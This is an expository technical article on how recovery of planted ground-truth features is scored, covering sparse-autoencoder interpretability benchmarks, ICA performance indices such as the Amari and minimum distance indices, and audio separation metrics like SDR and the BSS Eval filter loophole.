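# Measuring recovery of planted structure in synthetic interpretability benchmarks

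## Planted features and why recovery is hard to score

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal state. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called the activation vector. Many researchers think this vector is a sum of simpler parts, called features, which each stand for one property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Researchers have several methods for extracting features from a trained network, but no list of its true features to check the results against.

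Researchers also test interpretability methods on artificial data. They choose a set of features, mix them into vectors that resemble a network's activations, give the method only the vectors, and compare its output with the features they chose. These are called planted features, and a method recovers one when it returns something that matches it. Recovery is hard to score mostly because it is hard to decide what counts as a match.

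### The basic experiment

The experimenter first fixes N directions f₁, f₂, …, f_N, each a vector of length 1 in a space of D dimensions. Then, for every input, the experimenter decides which features are active and how strongly. The strength of feature i is its activation aᵢ, a number that is zero on most inputs. The data vector x is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its activation:

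x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_N f_N

Each new draw of activations gives a new x, and millions of these make up a training set. The method receives only these sums, and the directions and activations are held back to score what it recovers.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) set out the hypothesis that features in real networks are directions whose contributions add up, and tested it on small networks with invented features. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Later benchmarks use the same additive model on a larger scale. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active on an average input. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active. The average number of active features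 per input is called the L0 of the data. For example, three inputs with one, two and six active features have an L0 of 3.

In both benchmarks the features far outnumber the dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. This is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three directions in a plane, 120° apart. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 2, then x = 2f₁. Projecting x onto the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1, and replacing the negative numbers with zero gives 2, 0 and 0, which are exactly the planted activations. But when all three features are active with equal strength, they cancel and x is zero, so no method can tell this input from one with no active features. Recovery from superposition therefore depends on few features being active together.

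Some overlap is unavoidable. The largest overlap between any two of N unit vectors in D dimensions is at least √((N − D) / (D(N − 1))), a classical result called the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues cite. This minimum is 0.5 for the three directions in a plane, about 0.10 for 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, and about 0.035 for 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions.

### The method under test

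Most current benchmarks of this kind test sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rebuilds each vector x from a few active units out of a large set. These units are called latents, and each is a candidate feature. An encoder turns x into latent activations z = σ(W(x − b) + c), where W is a learned matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. A decoder computes the reconstruction x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b, where the vector dⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j. For example, a latent with decoder direction (1, 0) and activation 2 adds (2, 0) to the reconstruction.

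The decoder has the same form as the generative model, so researchers hope that the d's will match the f's. However, training only reduces the squared distance between x and x̂ and keeps the latents sparse. Some designs penalise activity, while the TopK design keeps only the k largest latent activations. L0 can be measured for latents as well as features, so one can check whether an SAE uses as many latents per input as the experimenter used features.

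Explained variance measures the quality of the reconstruction, and its formula does not include the planted features. It is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the total variance of the data. If the variance is 50 and the mean squared error is 15, explained variance is 0.7.

### Order, scale and sign

Even a perfect method cannot recover the planted features exactly as the experimenter specified them, because different labels and scales can produce the same data. Swapping the labels of features 1 and 2, along with their activations, leaves every sum unchanged. So does doubling the length of a direction and halving its activation, since 3 × f equals 1.5 × 2f. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, make the same points about an older problem, recovering two speakers' voices from two microphones that each pick up both. The volume and numbering of the voices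 cannot be recovered, so volume is usually set by a convention, such as giving every source unit variance. With sparse autoencoders, the convention is to give every direction length 1. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) therefore makes direction alone the target of recovery.

A feature's sign is also arbitrary, because (−a)(−f) equals af. Most SAEs remove this ambiguity by requiring activations to be non-negative. This causes trouble when the planted activations take both signs, because one non-negative latent can then cover only half of a feature's range. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a synthetic test with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 active at a time, and Gaussian activations, half of which are negative. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) notes that trained SAEs often contain pairs of latents pointing in nearly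 opposite directions, as one would expect if each latent covers half of a feature's range.

Song and colleagues score the absolute value of the similarity, so the sign of a latent's direction doesn't affect its score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do the same, though their planted activations are never negative. In that setting, a latent pointing exactly opposite to a planted feature would get the maximum score for direction but be useless for representing the feature.

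If the sources are Gaussian, the ambiguity extends beyond order, scale and sign. Hyvärinen and Oja show that a cloud of independent Gaussian values with equal variance looks the same after any rotation, so the original axes cannot be recovered from the data. For dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, sparsity can limit the ambiguity. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem which requires that different activation vectors with at most k non-zero entries always give different sums, and that the inputs cover enough combinations of features. Under these conditions, any two exact solutions with at most k active features per input agree up to order and scale.

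Both requirements are demanding. The three directions in a plane fail the first even at k = 2 if activations may be negative, because f₁ + f₂ = −f₃. For the second, the theorem relies on a suitable set of k × C(N, k)² inputs, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of N. For 16 features with 3 active, that is 940,800 inputs, but the experiment that accompanies the theorem used 50,000. Fewer than 940,800 may well suffice, but the theorem as stated does not cover the experiment.

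### Three meanings of "the same answer"

Identifiability theory, the branch of statistics that studies when data determine their hidden causes, has names for how much an answer may differ from the truth and still count as correct. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) sets out three such standards and illustrates them with an electrical circuit whose hidden quantities are temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V.

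| Standard | What may differ | An answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | Order, scale and sign | 2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V |
| Invertible linear map | Any reversible mixing of the quantities, plus a constant shift | Four different blends of T, R, I and V |
| Separate nonlinear function for each component | Order, and the curve on which each quantity is measured | tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V |

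The same output can be perfect by one standard and poor by another. Suppose a benchmark plants two perpendicular features in a plane, and a method returns the two axes rotated by 45°. If the standard is recovery up to a linear map, the output is perfect, because rotating the axes back restores the planted features. If the method must recover each planted direction individually, it fails, because each returned axis lies 45° from both planted axes.

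Each score implies one of these standards, even when its users don't mention it. A linear regression that predicts the true activations from the estimated ones gives the rotated answer a perfect score. A score that pairs single outputs with single features does not, and neither does the Amari index, which researchers in source separation use for the first standard. Someone who only wants to know whether information about resistance is present can accept a blend. Interpretability researchers usually want to attach a meaning to each latent separately, so a blend of four quantities is no use to them.

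All three definitions assume that a method has as many outputs as there are hidden quantities, which is seldom true of SAEs. Joshi and colleagues therefore extend the definitions to subsets. Under this extension, a method recovers a given set of features if some equally large set of its outputs satisfies the relevant definition, regardless of its other outputs.

### Pairing latents with features

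Scoring by the first standard requires a measure of similarity and a rule for matching latents to features. For directions, the measure is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors, whatever their lengths. For activations, the measure is usually correlation, the covariance of two series divided by the product of their standard deviations. The series 0, 1, 2 and 0, 10, 20 have a correlation of 1 despite their different scales.

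The obvious pairing rule takes the most similar pair first, sets it aside and goes on to the next. This can go badly wrong. Take two latents and two features with these similarities:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Latent B | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Taking the best pair first joins A to feature 1 and leaves B with feature 2, for an average of 0.50. The other pairing averages 0.825. Finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total is called the assignment problem. *The Hungarian method for the assignment problem* (Kuhn, 1955) describes it as assigning n people to n jobs to maximize the sum of their performance scores. Ten latents and ten features allow 3,628,800 pairings, but Kuhn's procedure, now usually called the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best one without trying them all. Its running time grows as a power of n, so benchmarks with thousands of features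 can use it.

### Directions, activations and reconstruction

Recovery can be scored by comparing the decoder directions, the latent activations or the reconstructed vectors with the planted ground truth, but success on one implies little about the others. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical directions but never be active together, or perpendicular directions but perfectly proportional activations, with exact reconstruction in both cases.

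A simple example of the second possibility is a feature planted in 100 dimensions, with the same value in every coordinate of its direction, and represented by 100 latents, one along each axis, that are always active together. The reconstruction is exact, and every latent's activation has a correlation of 1 with the planted activation. But each decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with the planted direction, and the code uses 100 latents to represent one planted feature.

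Knowing the directions does not determine the activations either. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well and yet, with positive probability, activate different latents. A benchmark that scores only directions would not detect this difference.

Reconstruction is the weakest evidence of the three. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) shows this with 200 SAEs trained on sums of 256 planted features in 64 dimensions, with at most about eight features active on an average input. The reconstruction loss, half the squared error, averaged at most 0.0056, while half the squared length of the data vectors averages roughly 5 to 9. No SAE recovered all 256 features. In the best of the ten settings, 3.6% of features had their own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, meaning an angle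 of at most about 18° between feature and latent.

The density of the codes explains much of this. An average input activated between 75 and 123 latents, counting even tiny activations, in a space of only 64 dimensions. With that many vectors, an SAE can rebuild almost anything from directions that have little to do with the planted ones. All 200 SAEs had the same plain design with a simple sparsity penalty, so the experiment does not show that other designs must fail in this way.

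### Duplicated, split, merged and missing

Between a clean match and no match lie several kinds of partial success, and a score has to treat each of them somehow.

A duplicated feature has two latents with the same direction. They are active on the same inputs and split the feature's activation between them, so an activation of 4 might be recovered as 1 and 3. One-to-one matching counts one latent as a match and pairs the other with a feature it does not resemble, or with none.

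A split feature, like a duplicated one, has several latents, but each handles only some of the inputs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. In the idealised split that Suvorikova and colleagues analyse, every piece keeps the original feature's direction, so its cosine similarity with the feature is 1. Activation similarity is lower. If two pieces carry equal shares of the feature's energy (its mean squared activation), each has an activation similarity of 0.71 with the whole feature, and with four equal pieces this falls to 0.5. Plascencia counts a feature as split when at least two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with it. That test uses only directions, so it cannot distinguish a split from a duplicate.

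In a merger, one latent represents two features that should be separate. An equal blend of two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Plascencia requires a merged latent to be within a distance of 0.05 of a weighted sum of two planted directions, with both weights at least 0.1 and neither cosine above 0.9. None of the 200 SAEs contained such a latent. But the definition covers only pairs, so an equal blend of three perpendicular features, which has a cosine of 0.58 with each, would count as neither a recovery nor a merger. Correlated or nested features produce other mixed cases, called hedging and absorption.

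A missing feature has no latent that resembles it, but its similarity score is rarely zero. Among 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it by chance. An average score can also exclude missing features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents on their 16,384 features. This leaves at least 12,288 features without a matched latent, and the paper's matched score averages only over the 4,096 pairs.

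## Independent component analysis: scoring an estimated unmixing matrix

Independent component analysis (ICA) extends the problem of two speakers and two microphones to any number of hidden signals, called sources, and any number of sensors. Researchers have tested ICA algorithms on planted sources since the 1990s, usually in the simplest setting, which has as many sources as sensors. In that setting, a single small matrix is enough to score an answer.

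### The gain matrix

The model is x = As, where s holds the values of p sources at one moment, x holds the p observations, and A is an invertible p × p mixing matrix. This is the same additive model as before, with the planted directions as the columns of A and the activations as the entries of s. If the sources are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, the data determine A up to the order and scale of its columns.

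An ICA algorithm returns an unmixing matrix W and estimates the sources as y = Wx. The experimenter knows A and can substitute it, which gives y = WAs. The product G = WA is the gain matrix, and its entry in row i and column j is the amount of source j in estimate i. Take this one as an example:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Estimate 2 | 0 | 1 |

Estimate 2 is exactly source 2. Estimate 1 is source 1 with half of source 2 leaking in.

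Because order and scale are arbitrary, comparing W with the inverse of A would penalise some perfect answers. Ilmonen, Nordhausen and colleagues (2012) therefore discuss scores based on G in *On asymptotics of ICA estimators and their performance indices*. Recovery is perfect when G has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column, so that each estimate contains a single source and each source appears in a single estimate.

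### The Amari index

Amari, Cichocki and Yang (1996), in *A New Learning Algorithm for Blind Signal Separation*, proposed a score that measures how far G is from this pattern. For each row, add up the absolute values of the entries, divide by the largest of them and subtract 1. A row with one non-zero entry gives 0, and a row of p equal entries gives p − 1. Then do the same for each column and add up all 2p results. Dividing by 2p(p − 1), the largest possible total, puts the score between 0 for perfect recovery and 1 for a matrix whose entries all have the same size:

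Amari index = [Σ over rows (sum of |entries| / largest |entry| − 1) + Σ over columns (sum of |entries| / largest |entry| − 1)] / (2p(p − 1))

In the example, the first row gives 1.5/1 − 1 = 0.5 and the second gives 0. The first column gives 0 and the second gives 1.5/1 − 1 = 0.5. The total is 1, and dividing it by 4 gives an index of 0.25.

The columns matter because a method can return the same source twice. If both estimates were almost pure copies of source 1, both rows would look almost perfect, and only the columns would show that source 2 is missing. Some ICA indices, such as the interference-to-signal ratio that Ilmonen and colleagues describe, use only the rows, so they miss this failure.

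Published Amari scores are on different scales. Amari and colleagues did not divide the total. *L1-Regularized ICA* (2024) also uses the undivided total and counts a run as successful if it falls below a threshold. Ilmonen and colleagues divide by p, while Astakhov, Stögbauer and colleagues, in *Spectral Mixture Decomposition by Least Dependent Component Analysis*, divide by 2p. With 30 sources (p = 30), the worst possible score is 1,740 for the undivided total, 58 after division by p, 29 after division by 2p, and 1 after division by 2p(p − 1).

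The choice of divisor can change the apparent result of an experiment. In *Linear Independent Component Analysis via Optimal Transport*, Jha, Besserve and Buchholz (2026) still score with the Amari index and divide by 2p. They compare their algorithm, OT-ICA, with the established FastICA on 10,000 samples of mixed continuous and discrete sources, averaging over ten trials. The second number in each cell below is that score divided by a further p − 1, which converts it to the scale from 0 to 1.

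| Sources | OT-ICA: divided by 2p / by 2p(p − 1) | FastICA: divided by 2p / by 2p(p − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.059 / 0.007 | 0.255 / 0.028 |
| 20 | 0.261 / 0.014 | 0.451 / 0.024 |
| 30 | 0.335 / 0.012 | 0.671 / 0.023 |

OT-ICA has the lowest error at every size on either scale. Between 10 and 30 sources, FastICA's published error more than doubles, but its error on the 0-to-1 scale falls slightly. The published error is divided by 2p, which gives the average total leakage in a row or column, while the 0-to-1 scale divides by 2p(p − 1), which gives the average leakage per unwanted entry. More sources mean more unwanted entries, so the total can grow even when the individual leaks do not.

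Jha and colleagues call a score below 0.1 near-perfect, below 0.3 good, and 0.5 or more a failure, regardless of the number of sources. However, the same score can reflect different recovery quality. Suppose the sources have equal variance and the leaks in one row add up to 0.3 of its largest entry. The estimate's correlation with the intended source is 0.96 if a single source causes all the leakage, but 0.998 if 29 sources leak equally.

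One of their experiments also gives some idea of how the scores relate to accuracy on a practical task. They used ICA to reconstruct a causal graph of four hidden variables from data in which an experimenter had intervened on each variable in turn. With shocks resembling low gene-expression counts, FastICA had an Amari score of 0.063 and identified the right variable for 95% of the interventions. With simulated counts for all four shocks, it scored 0.835 and identified the right variable for 48%. OT-ICA scored below 0.01 in both cases and made no mistakes. So a score in the "near-perfect" range, such as 0.063, can still come with some errors in identifying the variables.

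### Why the estimates need a common scale

Multiplying the first row of the example by 10 gives (10, 5). Estimate 1 is now 10 times larger, but it is the same blend of the two sources, so the separation has not changed. The row's term is still 15/10 − 1 = 0.5, but the second column now contains 5 and 1, so its term falls from 0.5 to 6/5 − 1 = 0.2. The total falls to 0.7 and the index to 0.175.

Rescaling an estimate multiplies every entry in its row by the same factor, which cancels when the row sum is divided by the row's largest entry. A column contains entries from different estimates, so the same ratio for a column depends on their relative scales. Rescaling estimate 1 can move the index in this example anywhere from just above 0.125 up to 0.375, the value it takes when the first row is doubled.

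Anyone who uses the index must therefore standardise the estimates first, usually to unit variance. If the sources are independent and have unit variance, estimate 1 in the original example has a variance of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, and dividing its row by √1.25 gives (0.89, 0.45). The Amari index is then 0.24, and starting from the row (10, 5) gives the same value.

### The minimum distance index

Ilmonen and colleagues proposed an index that does not need this step, because the best scale for each estimate is part of its definition. It is the smallest distance between the identity matrix and any matrix obtainable from G by reordering, rescaling and changing the sign of its rows:

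D = (1/√(p − 1)) × min ‖CG − I‖

Here C ranges over the matrices with exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column, I is the identity matrix, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since the best scale for a row can be zero.)

The best scales in the search over orders and scales can be calculated directly. When estimate i is paired with source j, the best scale brings row i of G as close as possible to a row with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. The squared distance that remains is 1 minus source j's share of the row, where the share is the squared entry for source j divided by the sum of all squared entries in the row. For independent sources with unit variance, this share is the fraction of the estimate's variance that comes from source j.

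The Hungarian algorithm then pairs estimates with sources to make the sum of the shares, S, as large as possible, which is an assignment problem. The index is D = √((p − S)/(p − 1)).

In the example, the squared entries of the first row are 1 and 0.25, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The shares in the second row are 0 and 1. Pairing each estimate with the source of the same number gives S = 1.8, while the opposite pairing gives 0.2. The index is therefore √(2 − 1.8), or about 0.45. Changing the first row to (10, 5) makes its squared entries 100 and 25 but leaves the shares and the index unchanged.

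The index lies between 0 and 1. The shares in each row add up to 1, so the average of S over all possible pairings is 1, and the best pairing gives at least 1. The index reaches 1 only when all rows of G are parallel, meaning that every estimate is the same signal up to scale. It therefore penalizes duplicates more heavily than the Amari index does. For example, if both rows of G are (1, 0.1), the minimum distance index is 1 and the Amari index is 0.55.

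The minimum distance index still depends on the scale of the true sources. Amari and colleagues illustrated their algorithm with three sources: random noise between −1 and 1, an oscillation of amplitude 0.1, and a square wave that switches between −0.01 and 0.01. Suppose an estimate of the square wave has the gain row (1, 0, 100). The unwanted entry is only 1% of the largest, and the square wave's share by the formula is 99.99%. But the noise is so much larger than the square wave that it makes up a quarter of the estimate's variance. This row would score as almost perfect on either index unless the experimenter first gave the sources equal variance.

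Ilmonen and colleagues considered removing this dependence too, by optimising over the scale of the sources as well as the estimates. The resulting index fails even with two sources, because it is zero for every gain matrix with non-zero diagonal entries and a single zero off the diagonal, including the example above.

### What a given distance means

Lietzén, Virta and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum Distance Index for BSS, Generalization, Interpretation and Asymptotics*, relate the index to the correlations between estimates and sources. They divide by √p where Ilmonen and colleagues divide by √(p − 1), which makes little difference when there are many sources. If the sources are uncorrelated with unit variance, and each estimate contains its own source at full strength plus some leakage from others, the squared index is 1 minus the average squared correlation between each estimate and its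 source. In the example, the squared correlations are 0.8 and 1, which average 0.9, so the squared index is 0.1 and the index is 0.32.

On this scale, an index of 0.1 corresponds to a typical correlation of 0.995 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, and an index of 0.01 to 40 decibels. This ratio is similar to, but simpler than, the signal-to-distortion ratios that audio researchers use. Lietzén and colleagues consider an index of 0.1 a very satisfactory separation.

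The minimum distance index D also shrinks predictably as the sample grows. For many ICA methods, the errors in the entries of W become approximately normal in large samples, with variances proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of samples. Ilmonen and colleagues proved that in this case n(p − 1)D² converges to a fixed distribution. To get its mean, multiply the variance of each off-diagonal entry by n, take the large-sample limit, and add the results. The typical index therefore falls as 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. They found no comparable result for the Amari index, because it depends on the scale of the estimates and uses absolute values where the minimum distance index uses squares.

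The prediction was checked on three sources with different distributions, using 5,000 to 100,000 samples and repeating each test 10,000 times. For FOBI, an early method, the predicted mean of n(p − 1)D² is 77.88. For a version of FastICA that extracts the sources one at a time, it is 50.74 or 31.78, depending only on which source the algorithm finds first. At 100,000 samples, these means correspond to typical index values of about 0.020, 0.016 and 0.013, respectively. The FOBI results approached their limit very slowly, so the formula is a poor guide to that method's accuracy in smaller samples.

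Theory also gives a lower limit on the mean, set by the best possible estimator when the source distributions are known. Researchers can use this limit to tell how much of an algorithm's error is avoidable and how much comes from limited data.

### Sources with more than one dimension

So far each source has been a single number at each moment, but some sources have several. A stereo song, for example, has left and right channels that depend strongly on each other but not on the channels of an unrelated song. Independent subspace analysis extends ICA to sources like these. An algorithm has to separate the independent groups of signals without separating the signals within each group.

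Theis (2005), in *Blind signal separation into groups of dependent signals using joint block diagonalization*, adapted the Amari index to this problem. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz (2007), in *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution via Linear Prediction*, give a normalised version for M sources of d dimensions each. It works as follows:

1. Divide the gain matrix into M × M blocks, each of size d × d.
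2. Replace each block with the sum of the absolute values of its entries.
3. Compute the ordinary Amari index of the resulting M × M table, dividing by 2M(M − 1).

The score is 0 only if each row of blocks and each column of blocks contains exactly one non-zero block, which can be any invertible matrix. For two stereo songs, each recovered pair of signals in a perfect answer can be any two different blends of one song's left and right channels, but must contain nothing from the other song. In identifiability theory, this is recovery up to a permutation of the groups and an invertible linear map within each group.

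Szabó and colleagues tested their algorithm on two stereo Beatles songs mixed with artificial echoes. With 75,000 samples, the average score was below 0.01. *Towards Nonstationary, Nonparametric Independent Process Analysis with Unknown Source Component Dimensions* (Szabó, 2010) extended the score to sources of different sizes by sorting the true and estimated groups by dimension before dividing the matrix into blocks. In one test, the algorithm had to find groups of 2, 3, 3 and 4 dimensions without being given their sizes.

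This is the oldest treatment of planted features that are subspaces rather than single directions. The score is less reliable away from zero, because the sum of absolute values in a block depends on the axes that describe the subspace. If each number in the 2 × 2 example is replaced by that number times a 2 × 2 identity matrix, the block sums are 2 and 1 in the first row and 0 and 2 in the second, and the score is still 0.25. Rotating the two signals of estimate 2 by 45° leaves the separation between the groups unchanged but raises the sum of the last block from 2 to 2.83, so the score falls to 0.21. Standardising the variances would not prevent this, because a rotation preserves them.

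### More features than dimensions

In superposition, the D × N matrix of planted directions, A, has more columns than rows, a case that source separation researchers call overcomplete. Such a matrix has no inverse that could turn the data back into the planted activations, so there is no true unmixing matrix to estimate. An N × D matrix W can still produce N estimates from the D-dimensional data. But all N estimates depend on the same D numbers, so the rank of WA (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most D. Perfect recovery requires WA to have exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column, and such a matrix has rank N, so no choice of W can achieve it.

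Reordering and rescaling the rows of G cannot raise its rank above D, and the squared distance between the N × N identity matrix and the nearest matrix of rank D is N − D. Even for the best W, the minimum distance index is therefore at least √((N − D)/(N − 1)). For Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, this bound is about 0.98, on a scale where 1 means that every estimate is the same signal.

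Such a score would be misleading for the three directions spaced 120° apart in a plane. Projecting the data onto them gives a gain matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. Its Amari index is 0.5, and its minimum distance index is 0.71, the lowest possible for three features in two dimensions. Yet setting the negative projections to zero recovers a single active feature exactly, as in the earlier example.

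That last step is nonlinear, and so is the encoder of a sparse autoencoder, so the amount of feature j in latent i is not fixed and no gain matrix describes the encoder. The extension by Lietzén and colleagues covers the case of fewer sources than observations, which is the opposite of superposition.

One alternative is to replace the gain matrix with a table of correlations between true and estimated activations. Ilmonen and colleagues note that their index can be computed from such a table, and activation MCC, now the more common score, also starts from one. A second alternative is to compare the mixing matrices, which does not require inverting A. Ilmonen and colleagues describe one such score in their review of earlier work, from a 2004 paper by Theis, Lang and Puntonet on overcomplete ICA. It measures the distance between the true and estimated mixing matrices after the best reordering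 and rescaling of the estimated columns. Comparing a sparse autoencoder's decoder directions with planted directions follows the same idea.

The same error can appear in different places in the two comparisons. In the 2 × 2 example, if the planted directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), A is the identity matrix and W equals G. Estimate 1 contains some of source 2, while estimate 2 is a perfect copy of its source. The estimated directions are the columns of the inverse of W, which are (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1). The first is exactly right, but the second has a cosine similarity of only 0.89 with the planted direction. The error would therefore appear in source 1 when comparing activations and in source 2 when comparing directions.

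## Audio source separation: splitting the error into kinds

A gain matrix cannot score recovery when there are more sources than sensors. Audio researchers often face this case, because a stereo song has two channels and usually more than two instruments. *Performance Measurement in Blind Audio Source Separation* (Vincent, Gribonval and Févotte, 2006) therefore scores the estimated signals directly. The evaluator needs the true sources and the noise, if any, but doesn't need to know how the algorithm works.

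A separated voice may contain leakage from a guitar, microphone hiss, or "burbling" sounds that the algorithm created. Listeners often find burbling more annoying than leakage, and leakage more annoying than hiss, so Vincent and colleagues score each kind of error separately instead of giving a single number.

### Three projections

A recording with T samples is a vector with T entries. Projecting the estimate onto a set of signals gives the weighted sum of those signals that comes closest to it. The method does this three times with a growing set:

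1. Project the estimate onto the true source alone. The result is the target part.
2. Project it onto all the sources. Whatever this adds to the target part is interference.
3. Project it onto all the sources and the noise signals. Whatever this adds is noise.

The rest of the estimate is the artifact. The four parts are perpendicular, so their energies (sums of squared entries) add up to the energy of the estimate. The scores are ratios of these energies in decibels (dB). Ratios of 1, 10 and 100 are 0, 10 and 20 dB.

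- Source-to-distortion ratio: SDR = 10 log₁₀(target / (interference + noise + artifact))
- Source-to-interference ratio: SIR = 10 log₁₀(target / interference)
- Sources-to-artifacts ratio: SAR = 10 log₁₀((target + interference + noise) / artifact)

A fourth ratio compares target plus interference with noise. If the energies of the target, interference, noise and artifacts are 100, 9, 1 and 4, SDR is 8.5 dB, SIR is 10.5 dB and SAR is 14.4 dB.

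Vincent and colleagues included interference in SAR's numerator to make SAR independent of SIR. Le Roux, Wisdom and colleagues (2018) object in *SDR* that SAR then improves when an estimate gets noisier. In the example, raising the interference from 9 to 100 lifts SAR from 14.4 to 17.0 dB, although the artifact is unchanged. They divide the target energy by the artifact energy instead, which gives 14.0 dB in both cases. With the target energy as the common numerator, the separate errors, as fractions of that energy, also add up to the total error: 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.14.

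When two sources are correlated, the order of the projections matters because the first assigns everything the sources share to the target. Suppose sources 1 and 2 have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and an algorithm returns source 2 instead of source 1. A quarter of the estimate's energy then counts as target and three quarters as interference.

Vincent and colleagues tried the scores on mixtures of cello, drums and piano. These are two of their results, with one number per instrument:

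| Mixture | Method | SDR (dB) | SIR (dB) | SAR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 instruments, 2 channels | JADE, an ICA algorithm | 26, 25 | 26, 25 | 72, 73 |
| 3 instruments, 2 channels | Clustering of sparse components | 4, 8, 15 | 19, 27, 31 | 4, 8, 15 |

JADE applies an unmixing matrix, which can only blend the sources, so nearly all its error is interference. *Proposals for Performance Measurement in Source Separation*, a 2003 paper by members of the same group, had proved that SIR has an upper limit for any method that applies a matrix to a mixture with more sources than channels, such as the second mixture. The clustering method, which is nonlinear, removes most of the interference but creates artifacts that account for nearly all of its error.

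### Pairing estimates with sources

Each score compares one estimate with one source. When the order of the estimates is unknown, Vincent and colleagues suggest comparing each estimate with every source and keeping the best result, so two estimates can match the same source. Later software pairs estimates with sources one-to-one. The Python library mir_eval uses the ordering with the highest mean SIR, and Scheibler (2021), in *SDR — Medium Rare with Fast Computations*, finds this ordering with the Hungarian algorithm.

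One-to-one pairing is harder to interpret when the number of sources varies. In *What's All the FUSS About Free Universal Sound Separation Data?*, Wisdom, Erdogan and colleagues (2020) built mixtures of one to four everyday sounds and trained a network with four outputs to separate them. After pairing outputs with sounds, they discarded any pair in which the true sound was silent or the output was more than 20 dB quieter than the quietest sound, so the average includes no score for a missed sound. They reported errors in the number of sounds separately. On test mixtures without reverberation, the network produced too few sounds in 25% of cases and too many in 15%.

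Missed sounds still lower the average indirectly, because the network's outputs must add up to the mixture, so a missed sound has to appear in the output for another sound. A sparse autoencoder has no such constraint and can leave a feature out of the reconstruction. A benchmark that averages over matched pairs therefore needs a separate count of missing features even more than an audio benchmark does. *SURF* (2026), a paper on sound separation, still reports counts of missed sounds alongside its quality score.

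### Allowed distortions

Before scoring anything, the evaluator has to decide which differences from the true source are acceptable. Vincent and colleagues call these allowed distortions and describe four kinds:

- a constant gain, which changes the volume of the whole recording
- a constant filter, which replaces each sample with a weighted sum of that sample and some earlier ones
- a gain that changes slowly over time
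- a filter that changes slowly over time

A filter can muffle a voice, add a short echo or remove some frequencies. Its weights are called taps. To allow filters with 512 taps, the evaluator replaces each source in the projections with 512 copies, each delayed by one sample more than the last. Any version of the true source that such a filter can produce then counts as target.

Which distortions to allow depends on the application. A filter changes the timbre of an instrument, so someone producing high-fidelity music may want to allow only a constant gain. Muffled speech is usually still intelligible, so a filter may be acceptable for speech. BSS Eval, the toolbox that implements the scores, also accepts several target sources at once. Févotte, Gribonval and Vincent (2005), in *BSS_EVAL Toolbox User Guide*, give the example of karaoke, where the voice must be removed but the balance of the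 instruments matters less.

The choice of allowed distortions can greatly change the SDR. In one test, cello and drums reached the microphones with echoes, and the algorithm tried to recover each instrument as the first microphone picked it up. The recovered cello had an SDR of −10 dB when only a constant gain was allowed and 10 dB when a 256-tap filter was allowed. Allowing more distortions can never lower the SDR, because the projection can then use more signals. Vincent and colleagues conclude that evaluation "only makes sense given a family of allowed distortions". The ranking of algorithms by average SDR was the same under every choice they tried, but they had few experiments and offered this only as a hypothesis.

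For planted features, the allowed distortions correspond to the standards of recovery in identifiability theory. If the sources may come in any order and each may be scaled by a constant gain, positive or negative, the standard is recovery up to permutation and rescaling.

### The filter loophole

By 2018, hundreds of papers had used BSS Eval, and most of those on single-channel recordings seemed to use a function that allows any constant 512-tap filter. At 16,000 samples per second, such a filter spans 32 milliseconds. To show how much damage this permits, Le Roux and colleagues took a recording of one man speaking and trained a filter to make its scale-invariant SDR (SI-SDR), which allows only a constant gain, as low as possible. The resulting filter let through only a couple of narrow frequency bands. SI-SDR was −4.7 dB, but BSS Eval's SDR was 11.6 dB. BSS Eval had fitted a similar filter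 and applied it to the true speech, so it compared two signals with the same frequencies missing.

A second test added faint noise to the speech and deleted more and more of its frequencies. SI-SDR fell steadily, but the toolbox's SDR stayed between 10 and 15 dB until almost no frequencies were left, and even rose when 40% of them were gone.

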